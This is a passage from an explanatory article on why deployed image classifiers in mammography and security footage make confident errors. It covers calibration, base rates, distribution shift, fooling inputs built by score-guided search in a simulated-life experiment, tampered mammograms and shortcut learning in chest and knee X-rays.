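# Confident errors by deployed image classifiers in medical scans and security footage, and what a simulated-life experiment says about them

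## What a classifier's score means, and what changes when it is deployed

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a mammogram "suspicious" or "not suspicious", or a video frame "gun" or "no gun". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights by training, which means running the program on images that people have labelled and adjusting the weights a little at a time so that its answers move closer to the labels. Hospitals use classifiers to help read scans, some schools use them to watch for weapons, and police forces use related software to compare faces.

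A classifier can do very well on a test and still go badly wrong on inputs unlike those in the test. In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) led a classifier with 99.97% test accuracy to make near-certain false detections of simulated life. This raises the question of whether classifiers deployed on real patients or live footage can fail in the same way. To answer it, we need to be clear about what the near-certain score means and what "confidently wrong" refers to, because people use the phrase for several different faults.

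### From pixels to a flag

An image reaches the program as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. A very common choice of function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. In a yes/no classifier the last layer produces a single raw output, z, which can be any number at all, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

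score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw output of 0 gives a score of 0.5, an output of 4 gives 0.982, and an output of 8 gives 0.9997. With more than two categories, a function called softmax converts the raw outputs into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People usually call such a score the classifier's confidence.

The system then compares the score with a threshold and flags any input that reaches it. Normally a manufacturer, a hospital or a user chooses the threshold, rather than the classifier learning it in training. Products also use different scales. Insight MMG, the mammography program in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gives scores from 0 to 100, and an earlier study had set its threshold at 40 to match the average radiologist's specificity (defined below) in ordinary screening. Transpara, the program in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the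 interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100 and by default marks those above 60. A score of 60 therefore does not mean the same thing in both programs, and there is no reason to read it as a 60% chance of cancer in either.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold for flagging a case increases specificity but reduces sensitivity. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* gives an example from 2,257 mammography examinations that human readers had recalled for a closer look. A program scored each suspicious finding from 0 to 95. Dismissing the findings that scored below 1 would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to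 91.1%.

Neither figure answers what a radiologist or a security guard wants to know when a flag appears, which is how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged inputs that are true cases, and it depends on the base rate, meaning how common true cases are among everything the system examines:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

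Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and run it on a million inputs.

| True cases among the inputs | True cases flagged | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 450,000 | 25,000 | about 95% |
| 0.8% | 7,200 | 49,600 | about 13% |
| One in a million | 0.9 (on average) | 50,000 | about 1 in 55,000 |

The classifier is the same in every row. Developers often test on collections where half the images are true cases, so test reports tend to give results like those in the top row.

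The middle row is close to real breast screening. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography software on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services, which had found cancer in 0.8% of the women. Counting only those cancers, the software had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 94.1%, giving a positive predictive value just under 11%. When the researchers also counted cancers found over the following 39 months, some apparent false positives proved correct, and the share of flagged women with cancer rose to about 14%. Sensitivity fell to 54.1%, because the recount added many cancers that both the software and the human readers had missed. So even sensitivity depends on the length of follow-up.

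The bottom row is more like a camera watching for an event that almost never happens. The classifier would need a specificity of about 99.9999% for half of its flags to be right at that base rate.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) gives the standard example that about 80% of the predictions a model makes with 80% confidence should be correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort predictions into bins by score and take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

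Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. A program that gave every mammogram a score of 0.008 would be perfectly calibrated in a population where 0.8% of women have cancer, but it would not help identify which women have it.

Scores very near 1 are also much more common than one might expect. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that the median top score exceeds 0.99999 for a well-trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. This is partly because the penalty used in training is usually the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. That penalty keeps shrinking as the score approaches 1, so training continues to raise scores long after the answers are right.

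Some networks, however, are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that several newer networks were right more often than their scores implied on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, which fell to 0.016 once the researchers divided all its raw outputs by a single well-chosen constant. The newer networks' calibration error also fell as the photographs became more distorted. But when the researchers adapted ConvNeXt and others to photographs of skin lesions and then degraded those photographs, the older pattern returned, and calibration error rose along with mistakes. The researchers attribute the results on web images mainly to training on vast amounts of similar data. Medical developers rarely have that much data, so the finding may not help them much.

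### When the data change

All of these figures depend on both the classifier and the data it is applied to. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or tune the system and the data it receives in use. The inputs, the base rate, or the relation between image and label can change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) divides distribution shift more finely.

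The most familiar problem is a change in the inputs. In the British data, Google's software flagged 6.3% of women whose images came from an older Hologic scanner and 10.9% of those scanned with a newer Hologic model. Security camera images can change in a similar way because of poor light, fog, a smeared lens or heavy video compression. Hekler and colleagues tested distortions including fog, blur and compression at five levels of severity, and found that accuracy fell as severity rose. Corrections they had fitted on clean images helped with mild distortion but were counterproductive with severe distortion. One network, EVA, was worse calibrated with the correction than without it.

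A changed base rate can do as much damage, even if the images look the same as before. Suppose a hospital moves a classifier from a specialist clinic, where half the patients have cancer, to general screening, where 0.8% do. Its scores were calibrated in the clinic, so a score of 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1 in favour of cancer. In screening, the starting odds are 1 to 124 instead of 1 to 1. The image provides equally strong evidence in both settings, so the new odds are 19 to 124, or about a 13% chance of cancer, but the screen still displays 0.95. A gun detector has the same problem if its developers trained it on a collection where half the pictures contain guns and a school then runs it on corridor footage, where guns are rare.

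The relation between image and label changes when the same image should get a different label in a different place. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres that use slightly different grading scales, or where trainees label the images at one centre and senior radiologists do so at another. Similarly, security software might be trained to report loitering at a station where staff take it to mean two minutes of standing still, then installed at a station where they take it to mean ten, so identical footage could need different labels. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without explicit assumptions about what changed, and suggest that someone may have to relabel part of the data.

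*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) explains that a new scanner and a rise in disease can shift a classifier's scores in much the same way, even though they need different remedies. A light adjustment of the scores often handles a changed base rate, but it may make calibration a good deal worse if the scanner has changed. Outside knowledge, such as how common the disease is, can sometimes distinguish the two causes. The classifier in the table would flag 10.9% of women only if about 7% of them had cancer, nearly nine times the rate in the British services, so an unusually sick group of women is an unlikely explanation for a jump like the one on the newer Hologic scanner. The cause of a smaller jump would be harder to identify this way.

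### Unfamiliar inputs and hard ones

A faint shadow on a mammogram is hard to classify, but the training data contained many like it. Radiologists disagree about such shadows too, so a middling score is reasonable. An X-ray of a hand, sent to the same program by mistake, is easy for a person to recognize but unlike anything in the training data (an out-of-distribution input). Ideally, the score would fall for the hand too, but nothing in ordinary training makes that happen.

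*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to separate cats from dogs. Given an airplane, the network still has to divide its confidence between "cat" and "dog", and it may strongly favor one if the airplane has a feature that separates the two animals. The score measures which of the known labels fits better, so it can be high even when none of them fits.

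They also measured how often this goes wrong, using 14 networks trained on ImageNet. They set a cutoff on confidence, and on similar measures, so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed as well. Meanwhile, familiar photographs that contained several objects tended to get unsure scores, although they came from the very collection on which the networks had trained. (Developers have other ways to screen inputs, with problems of their own.)

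### Why the score can approach 1 far from the training data

Li and colleagues' airplane gets a high score by coincidence, but images can also get high scores in a more systematic way, as the simplest possible classifier shows. Let the raw output be a weighted sum of the pixel values, with no constant. Suppose an image gives a raw output of 4, and so a score of 0.982. Doubling every pixel value doubles the raw output to 8 and raises the score to 0.9997. The image looks no more like a gun than before, but it is further from the pictures used to set the weights, and the sigmoid converts the extra distance into near-certainty. If the raw output had started at −4, the doubling would have produced a score of 0.0003, which is equally close to certainty that the image does not show a gun.

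Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in a large class of real networks. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region it computes every output as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If an image is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are finite in number and have no dents. From then on, each category's raw output changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. Barring exact ties, one category's output pulls ahead of the rest by a gap that grows without limit, so its score tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting image.

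Real images cannot be scaled up that far, because pixels have a maximum brightness, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to them. So they multiplied random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the result to legal pixel values. Across four networks, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still scored above 95% confidence. For the network that read house numbers, the typical multiplier was 28, which would push nearly every pixel to full brightness, so the clipped image must have looked more like an overexposed frame than television static. On smoothed noise that had not been scaled up, average confidence was much lower, between 46% and 83% depending on the network, so unfamiliar input alone was not enough to produce near-certainty.

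Later work has narrowed the result. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) points out that layer normalisation, a step in many current networks that rescales the numbers inside the network for each input, keeps raw outputs within limits however extreme the input. Batch normalisation, an older technique that relies on averages from the training data, does not. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related bound for idealised, infinitely wide networks. It also proves that without the normalising step, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit, and gives the example of a robot whose camera records pixels brighter than any in its training data.

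Even when the raw output is bounded, the score can still be very high. If the limit is 8, the score can reach 0.9997. Rashid and colleagues go further and add a "none of these" category, designed so that its raw output outgrows all the others far from the data. This prevents any ordinary category's score from tending to 1 there.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against a general rule that classifiers become more confident as inputs become less familiar. Across eight datasets with shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs, it found that as inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards the best guess a network could make without any input. The paper's explanation is that learned features respond only weakly to unfamiliar content, so the signal weakens as it passes through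 the layers and the network's built-in constants largely determine the output. Adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake, were an exception.

These findings are compatible because Hein's construction makes the signal larger, whereas an unfamiliar scene often makes it weaker. But whether the drift that Kang and colleagues describe is safe depends on the constant score it approaches, which is the classifier's guess without seeing the image. That guess is 0.5 for a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, but 0.008 for one trained on data where 0.8% of images showed cancer. The second classifier would give a tumour in a very unfamiliar image a low score and fail to flag it.

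### Errors that need different remedies

A confident false positive is a score near 1 for something that is not in the image, such as "dog" for the airplane. Raising the threshold hardly helps, because a threshold high enough to reject the error would also reject the true cases.

A confident miss is a score near 0 for a true case. It attracts less attention because nothing appears on anyone's screen. Google's software missed three quarters of the 336 cancers in the British data that surfaced between screening rounds. It is hard to judge how many of these misses were classifier errors, since some tumours may not have been visible at the time, and a low score is reasonable for an image with no visible tumour.

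The remaining error can look like a surge in false positives even when the classifier is working well. Researchers measure how well scores rank inputs with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier with an excellent AUC can still flag far too much if its threshold is set wrong. Kelly and colleagues encountered this problem when they installed Google's software at two London screening services in a silent trial, where its output did not affect anyone's care. The AUC was 0.98, as good as in the older data. But the team had set the thresholds using images from 2016, and in 2023 the software flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, and the software's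 rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

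## The digital-organism experiment that raised the question

Avida is a software world in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. The computational biologist Christoph Adami devised it in 1993, according to *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* (Cooper, 2026). Each organism is a program written with a set of 26 instructions, which researchers label a to z, so a program nine instructions long looks like a nine-letter nonsense word. Very few such programs copy themselves well enough to start a growing colony. Gupta and Adami used these replicators to represent life in their experiment.

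Avida suits this kind of test because researchers know exactly which very short programs can replicate. C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map*, tested every possible string of nine instructions, about 5.43 trillion, and found 36,171 replicators, or one in 150 million. Anyone can therefore check a classifier's output for any nine-instruction string against a complete list of answers, which radiologists don't have for tumours.

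*Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) explains that a program's instructions interact in complex ways, so in general nobody can tell from its sequence of letters whether it will replicate without running it. Gupta and Adami trained a classifier to judge from the letters anyway.

### An easy test

They put 80% of the replicators into a training set, 10% into a set for monitoring training, and 10% into a test set. For each replicator they added one non-replicator, drawn at random from all possible nine-letter strings. This gave 57,872 training strings and 7,236 test strings, half of them replicators. The classifier was a small neural network that turned each letter into 32 numbers, passed the 288 numbers through two layers, and produced a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flagged all 3,618 replicators in the test set and wrongly flagged 2 of the 3,618 non-replicators,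 which gives the 99.97% accuracy.

The task was easier than it sounds, partly because replicators resemble one another. C G and Adami found that more than 90% of them belong to a single cluster, in which any replicator can be turned into any other by changing one letter at a time, with every program along the way also a replicator. This count treats rotations of a program as the same program. A replicator in the test set therefore probably had close relatives in the training set, while random strings rarely look anything like a replicator.

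Gupta and Adami's comparison with simpler methods shows how easy the task was. Logistic regression gives each letter in each position a fixed number of points and adds up the nine results. It cannot represent how instructions work together, which copying depends on, yet it reached 99.96% on the test. So a classifier could do nearly perfectly by learning which letters are typical of replicators at each position. An earlier study of the 914 replicators with eight instructions, *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), had already found such patterns. Those replicators fall into two families, one marked by the letter pairs "fg" and "gb" and the other by "hc" and "rc". Gupta and Adami saw the same patterns in the nine-letter replicators.

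### Climbing the score

They then used the classifier's own score to build strings that would get a high one. The procedure, called a greedy hill climb, goes like this:

1. Start from a string, either one letter repeated nine times or nine random letters.
2. Change one randomly chosen letter and have the classifier score the new string.
3. Keep the change if the score went up, and otherwise undo it.
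4. Repeat until the classifier has scored 300 strings.

The search needs no access to the network's weights. Gupta and Adami ran it 30 times from each of 52 starting strings, for 1,560 runs in total. From random starts, the average score was 0.32 after 25 queries, 0.83 after 50 and 0.997 after 100. By 150 queries, it rounded to 1.0000. The search undoes many of the changes it tries, and Adami told Cooper that about 15 kept changes are enough.

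None of the 1,560 runs ended on a replicator. Many ended on the same strings; for example, 14 runs from one-letter starts finished at "yvwgwcwwb". A string like this is a fooling input, one built by search to score highly for a category it doesn't belong to.

The network got 99.97% of the test strings right, although it had never seen them. Smith (2026) is therefore mistaken to write, in the university's announcement, *It’s disturbingly easy to trick AI into seeing aliens*, that the results looked far less impressive once the researchers tried examples the network had never seen. The difference is that Gupta and Adami drew the test strings without regard to their scores, whereas the hill climb kept only changes that raised the score. This matters for hospitals because the patients they scan aren't normally selected for producing high scores.

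### Other searches and other classifiers

Gupta and Adami also varied the search while keeping the classifier fixed. The table gives each run's highest score within its budget, averaged over the runs.

| How the search chose what to keep | One-letter starts | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk: keep every change | 29% | 19% |
| Usually keep improvements, sometimes accept a lower score | 47% | 43% |
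| Population, with small contests to decide which strings reproduce | 76% | 87% |
| Population, with only the top-scoring strings reproducing | 98% | 99% |
| Greedy hill climb | 100% | 100% |

The random walk is the most important control because it makes the same kind of change as the hill climb but ignores the score. Even when only the best of about 300 strings from each walk is counted, the average is just 19% to 29%. Random walks find some false positives, but reaching near-certainty reliably required selection.

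Changing the classifier made less difference, except with a random forest. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) all reached 100% confidence without finding a single true replicator. The random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, reached only 41% confidence from one-letter starts, where 13% of runs ended on a true replicator, and 75% from random starts, where 26% did.

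Gupta and Adami call this "minor resistance", but that understates it. Only one string in 150 million is a replicator, so a search that finds one in a quarter of its runs must be guided by the score. The forest still made confident mistakes, with an average score of at least 66% in the random-start runs that ended on a non-replicator. But its resistance doesn't fit well with Gupta and Adami's statement that all machine learning methods share the vulnerability, because they had tested seven methods on one dataset and one of the seven behaved quite differently.

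### Were the false strings unfamiliar?

Gupta and Adami attribute the failure to out-of-distribution inputs, and Adami told Cooper that users will be fine if they know their test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The experiment gives some reason to doubt both claims.

They drew their non-replicators uniformly from the whole space, so each false string was as likely to appear in the training set as any other non-replicator. An X-ray of a hand sent to a mammography program, by contrast, is outside the range of images the program was trained on. The false strings were closer to real replicators than most strings. Most runs ended three or four letter changes from the nearest replicator. By a simple count, at most 0.9% of all nine-letter strings lie within three changes of a replicator, and at most 34% lie within four.

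The training set contained few near misses. By the same count, no more than about 260 of its 28,936 non-replicators would be expected to lie within three changes of a replicator. Within that distance, replicators therefore outnumbered non-replicators by more than 100 to 1 in the training data, although non-replicators are far more common there in reality. Given those examples, it was reasonable for the network to learn to give a high score to anything resembling a replicator. Adding near misses might have helped a good deal, but Gupta and Adami do not report trying it.

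A search can also find a classifier's errors inside the data distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, in a space of 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then ran a search that could move only along the sphere, so every point it tried was a legitimate data point, and it still found errors. On the inner sphere, of radius 1, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

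Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, for this task, any classifier that gets a small constant fraction of points wrong must have errors close to most points, because there are so many directions in which to move. A rough version of the argument works for Avida. Each string has 22,725 others within two letter changes. If the two test errors reflect a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,800, and if the false positives were spread evenly, a typical string would have about a dozen of them within two changes. But they cluster around certain patterns, so the search has to make more changes to reach one.

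Unfamiliarity alone had some effect. A random draw would produce a string of one repeated letter only about once in 200 billion tries. These strings had an average score of 0.14 before the search changed anything, compared with 0.0000 for the random starting strings.

Something similar happens in DNA design, where researchers often use a trained model to estimate how well a new sequence would work. Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident Oracles*, found that one such model gave scores of 0.78 and 0.86 to strings made entirely of the DNA letter A or entirely of T, although the highest value in its data was 0.73. Design software searches for high scores as its normal purpose, not as an attack on the model. One design method ranked first under all five versions of the scoring model that the team trained, yet fewer than 30% of its sequences passed the team's checks of biological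 plausibility.

### Three billion false positives

Even without the hill climb, the classifier would be nearly useless for finding replicators, because they are so rare. It wrongly flagged two of 3,618 non-replicators, a false-positive rate of about 0.055%. At that rate, it would produce about 3 billion false positives across all 5.43 trillion strings, or some 83,000 for every true replicator. Although 99.94% of its flags were correct in the balanced test, only about one in 83,000 would be correct among strings drawn at random from the whole space.

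The error rate is estimated from only two errors, so it is imprecise, but the conclusion is the same at either end of the exact 95% confidence interval. That interval runs from about 0.007% to 0.20%, which means 360 million to 11 billion false positives, or 10,000 to 300,000 per replicator.

The random walk offers a rough check on this. A random change to a random string gives another random string, so a walk from a random start visits about 300 random strings. The best score in a walk averages 0.193, so the average score of a random string must be at least 0.193/300, or 0.064%. This isn't quite the same quantity as the share of strings above the threshold, but it's close to 0.055%.

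The base rate also affects how to read "100% confidence". The training set had one non-replicator for every replicator, while the full space has 150 million for every replicator. If the scores were perfectly calibrated on the balanced set, a score of 0.9999 would mean odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of a replicator there, but only 1 to 15,000 for a string drawn from the full space. That string would need a score above about 0.999999993 to be more likely than not to replicate. Much of the apparent overconfidence therefore comes from the change in base rate. Strings that a search selected for their scores should replicate even less often than this correction implies.

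Adami also says in Smith's article that so many sequences could mislead the network that the chance of meeting one is substantial. That chance depends on whether one counts all the strings tested or only those the classifier flags. A random string has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being a false positive, but if someone runs the classifier on many random strings, nearly all the strings it flags will be false positives.

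### Fooling images

The idea of building inputs to get high scores came from work on images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a collection of images and keeps those that score best. They had hoped to get recognizable pictures but got abstract patterns and static that networks labelled as familiar objects, sometimes with more than 99.99% confidence. With AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet photographs, the median confidence was 88% for regular patterns and 22% for images evolved pixel by pixel.

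Their leading explanation is that a classifier only has to draw boundaries between categories. The region it labels "starfish" can be vastly larger than the part containing photographs of starfish, so an image deep inside the region can get a high score while looking nothing like a starfish.

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) produced fooling images with the same kind of hill climb that Gupta and Adami later used in Avida. It starts with a black image and a target category, such as "fountain". Each step sets one of the three colour channels of a random pixel to a random value and keeps the change if the score for "fountain" rises. The researchers allowed 50,000 queries for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories and tested three networks published between 2012 and 2020. AlexNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

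| Network | Median score | Mean score | Median share of pixels changed | Median score after retraining, with triple the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 75.4% | 2.35% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 1.25% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 3.62% | 99.99% |

The images are almost entirely black, with scattered coloured dots. For the two convolutional networks, the search did much worse on a minority of categories, which lowered the means. The search was least successful when it began with random pixels, and ResNet-50 was the most resistant to it.

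These images are much more clearly out-of-distribution than the Avida strings, since nobody would expect to find them in a collection of photographs. But they also took a great deal of selection to produce. Even for ViT-B/16, the easiest network to fool, the median score took 13,700 queries to reach 95%, and the search needed the numerical score after every change.

For the last column, the researchers added a category for fooling images, trained on 10,000 examples, and ran the search again. The scores didn't fall, but the comparison is uneven because the search now had 150,000 queries per category instead of 50,000. The researchers had also retrained only the final layer of each network. Their conclusion that retraining offers no meaningful resilience is too strong for their own results. When they used the older pixel-by-pixel evolutionary method on ResNet-50, with the same number of queries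 before and after, retraining cut the median score from 79.5% to 2.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues had mixed results as well. When they trained a new ImageNet network with fooling images as an extra category, the median score for evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Fifteen rounds of the same retraining did not help a network that classifies handwritten digits. It seems retraining sometimes protects a network against one way of making fooling images but not another.

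### Tampered mammograms

A medical version of the problem appeared in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021). The University of Pittsburgh researchers first trained a classifier on mammograms from 1,284 women. They then trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to make realistic fake images, to insert cancerous-looking tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from those that showed cancer.

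The classifier had correctly labelled 363 of the original test images. After the alterations, it changed its answer on 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancers worked better than inserting them, as the classifier labelled 42 of 44 altered cancer images negative and 209 of 319 altered normal images positive. Five breast radiologists then looked at a mixture of real and altered images. Before any training on the fakes, they spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered ones.

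Researchers describe both this and SPOOF as fooling a classifier, but the failures are different. A black image with coloured dots contains no fountain, and no person would think it did. If someone erases a tumour from a mammogram and the classifier finds no cancer, it has arguably read the image correctly. The error is in the image, which no longer matches the patient, and several of the radiologists also missed most of the changes. Protecting the files might solve this problem, but better classification wouldn't.

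The attacker also needs access to the images. In its announcement, the university medical centre (UPMC, 2021) suggested that possible motives include insurance fraud and a company's wish to influence a clinical trial. The senior author, Shandong Wu, said the aim was to show that such an attack is possible. The experiment used stored images at reduced resolution and only one, fairly weak classifier, which found just 44 of the 74 real cancer images in the test set at the threshold used. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are specific to that model and need testing on larger, external datasets.

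### From Avida to scanners and cameras

The warning about everyday devices comes from the university's announcement, in which Smith writes that the weakness could be a problem as AI moves into medical scanners, security cameras and self-driving cars. Smith also quotes Adami as saying that people need an independent way to check the software's work, with "a human in the loop". Nguyen and colleagues had discussed security cameras more than a decade earlier, but they were considering deliberate attacks, such as someone showing a face-recognition system a noise pattern instead of a face.

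Gupta and Adami are more careful in the paper, even about the search for life. Their experiment assumes that living things store information in unbranched chains of molecules, and they accept that relaxing this assumption weakens their conclusions. Real missions would mostly analyse chemical measurements, such as the masses of molecules and their fragments in mass spectra, rather than sequences. Gupta and Adami write that their study "can only suggest a vulnerability" in such methods, and that someone should try the same attack on real measurements. They expect larger spaces of possibilities to contain more false positives, and ones that look less like real examples. The SPOOF images fit that expectation, but they were made using general-purpose photograph classifiers, not classifiers for medical scans or security footage.

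A rover on Mars wouldn't be running a hill climb either. Its samples might well be unfamiliar, and life might be extremely rare among them, but nothing would be adjusting the rocks to raise the score. Caleb Scharf of NASA's Ames Research Center, who co-leads a project on AI tools for finding life, told Cooper that algorithms could avoid the trap by allowing for unknown categories instead of having to choose between life and non-life. The extra category in SPOOF was a similar remedy, and it worked poorly against a persistent search. It might work considerably better on samples that nobody has optimized to fool it.

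### Five questions for systems in use

The Avida experiment combined several conditions that need not occur together in a hospital or a school corridor. For any error by a deployed classifier, it is therefore worth asking about each of them separately:

1. **Was the score high?** A flag that barely reaches a low threshold is not a confident error, and a higher threshold might prevent it.

2. **Was the input unfamiliar?** This takes a comparison with the training data, since a surprising mistake can occur on an ordinary image. If the input was ordinary, the training data may have lacked near misses, as they did in Avida.

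3. **Did anything select for high scores?** An attacker might, but so does any software that compares an image with millions of candidates and returns the one that scores best.

4. **Did the base rate differ from the test?** In Avida, this difference alone would make nearly every flag false.

5. **Did an independent check work?** In Avida, running the program settles the matter. A second classifier trained on similar data is a much weaker check: when Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of three different networks, they still produced fooling images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of 1,000 categories. The check also has to happen before anyone acts on the flag.

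## Scan-reading models that answer from the wrong cue, or from no image

In Avida, a search kept changing the input until the classifier gave it a high score. Medical classifiers can also go wrong on ordinary, unaltered scans. Training rewards any cue that predicts the label, including cues unrelated to the disease. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and reliance on it shortcut learning.

*SHORTKIT-ML* gives the example of chest drains and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, so many X-rays labelled with the condition show one, and a classifier can do well on stored X-rays by detecting the drain. But *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) warns that in an emergency department it might miss the patients who don't have a drain yet, who are the ones still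 in need of a diagnosis.

### Beer and beans in knee X-rays

In a study announced in December 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer or ate refried beans, which no X-ray can show. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a publicly funded American study of knee arthritis. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where guessing would give 0.5.

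Those figures would be poor for a diagnostic test, but they are remarkable for predicting beer drinking from knee scans. They don't measure how confident the networks were.

According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the cues included the model of X-ray machine and its location. Eating habits vary from place to place, so a network that can identify the clinic can presumably predict something about the patient's diet. When the researchers removed differences in manufacturer or site, the networks picked up other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the announcement from the hospital system that led the study, calls these attempts "only marginally successful". The networks could also identify the year an X-ray was taken.

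Some of the signal may have come from the knees themselves, since men's knees are larger on average and men tend to drink more beer. Hill says in the announcement that the problem goes beyond clues to race or gender.

The researchers also caution that showing a network can learn a cue doesn't prove that it uses the cue when trained for something else. Testing that requires varying the cue and checking whether the diagnosis changes with it, which Zech and colleagues had already done for pneumonia.

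### Recognizing the hospital

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels were positive for pneumonia on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled their X-rays also counted cases in which the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

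A classifier trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It would be natural to conclude that it read lungs less well in Indiana. However, its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure was higher because the classifier could tell the two hospitals apart. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. So the Indiana result was roughly in line with the classifier's ability inside a single hospital, and 0.931 was the misleading number. (The Indiana figure is imprecise, since the set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.)

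To test how easily the hospital could be identified from an image, the team trained another network to do it. It correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which often looked different at different hospitals. Covering the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

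A model trained at a single hospital may still answer from the wrong cue. A network separated Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without a mistake, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the department as a cue for pneumonia. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images.

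The researchers then tested whether the pneumonia classifier used the hospital as a cue. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospital systems, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying each system's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new X-rays from those two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
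| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

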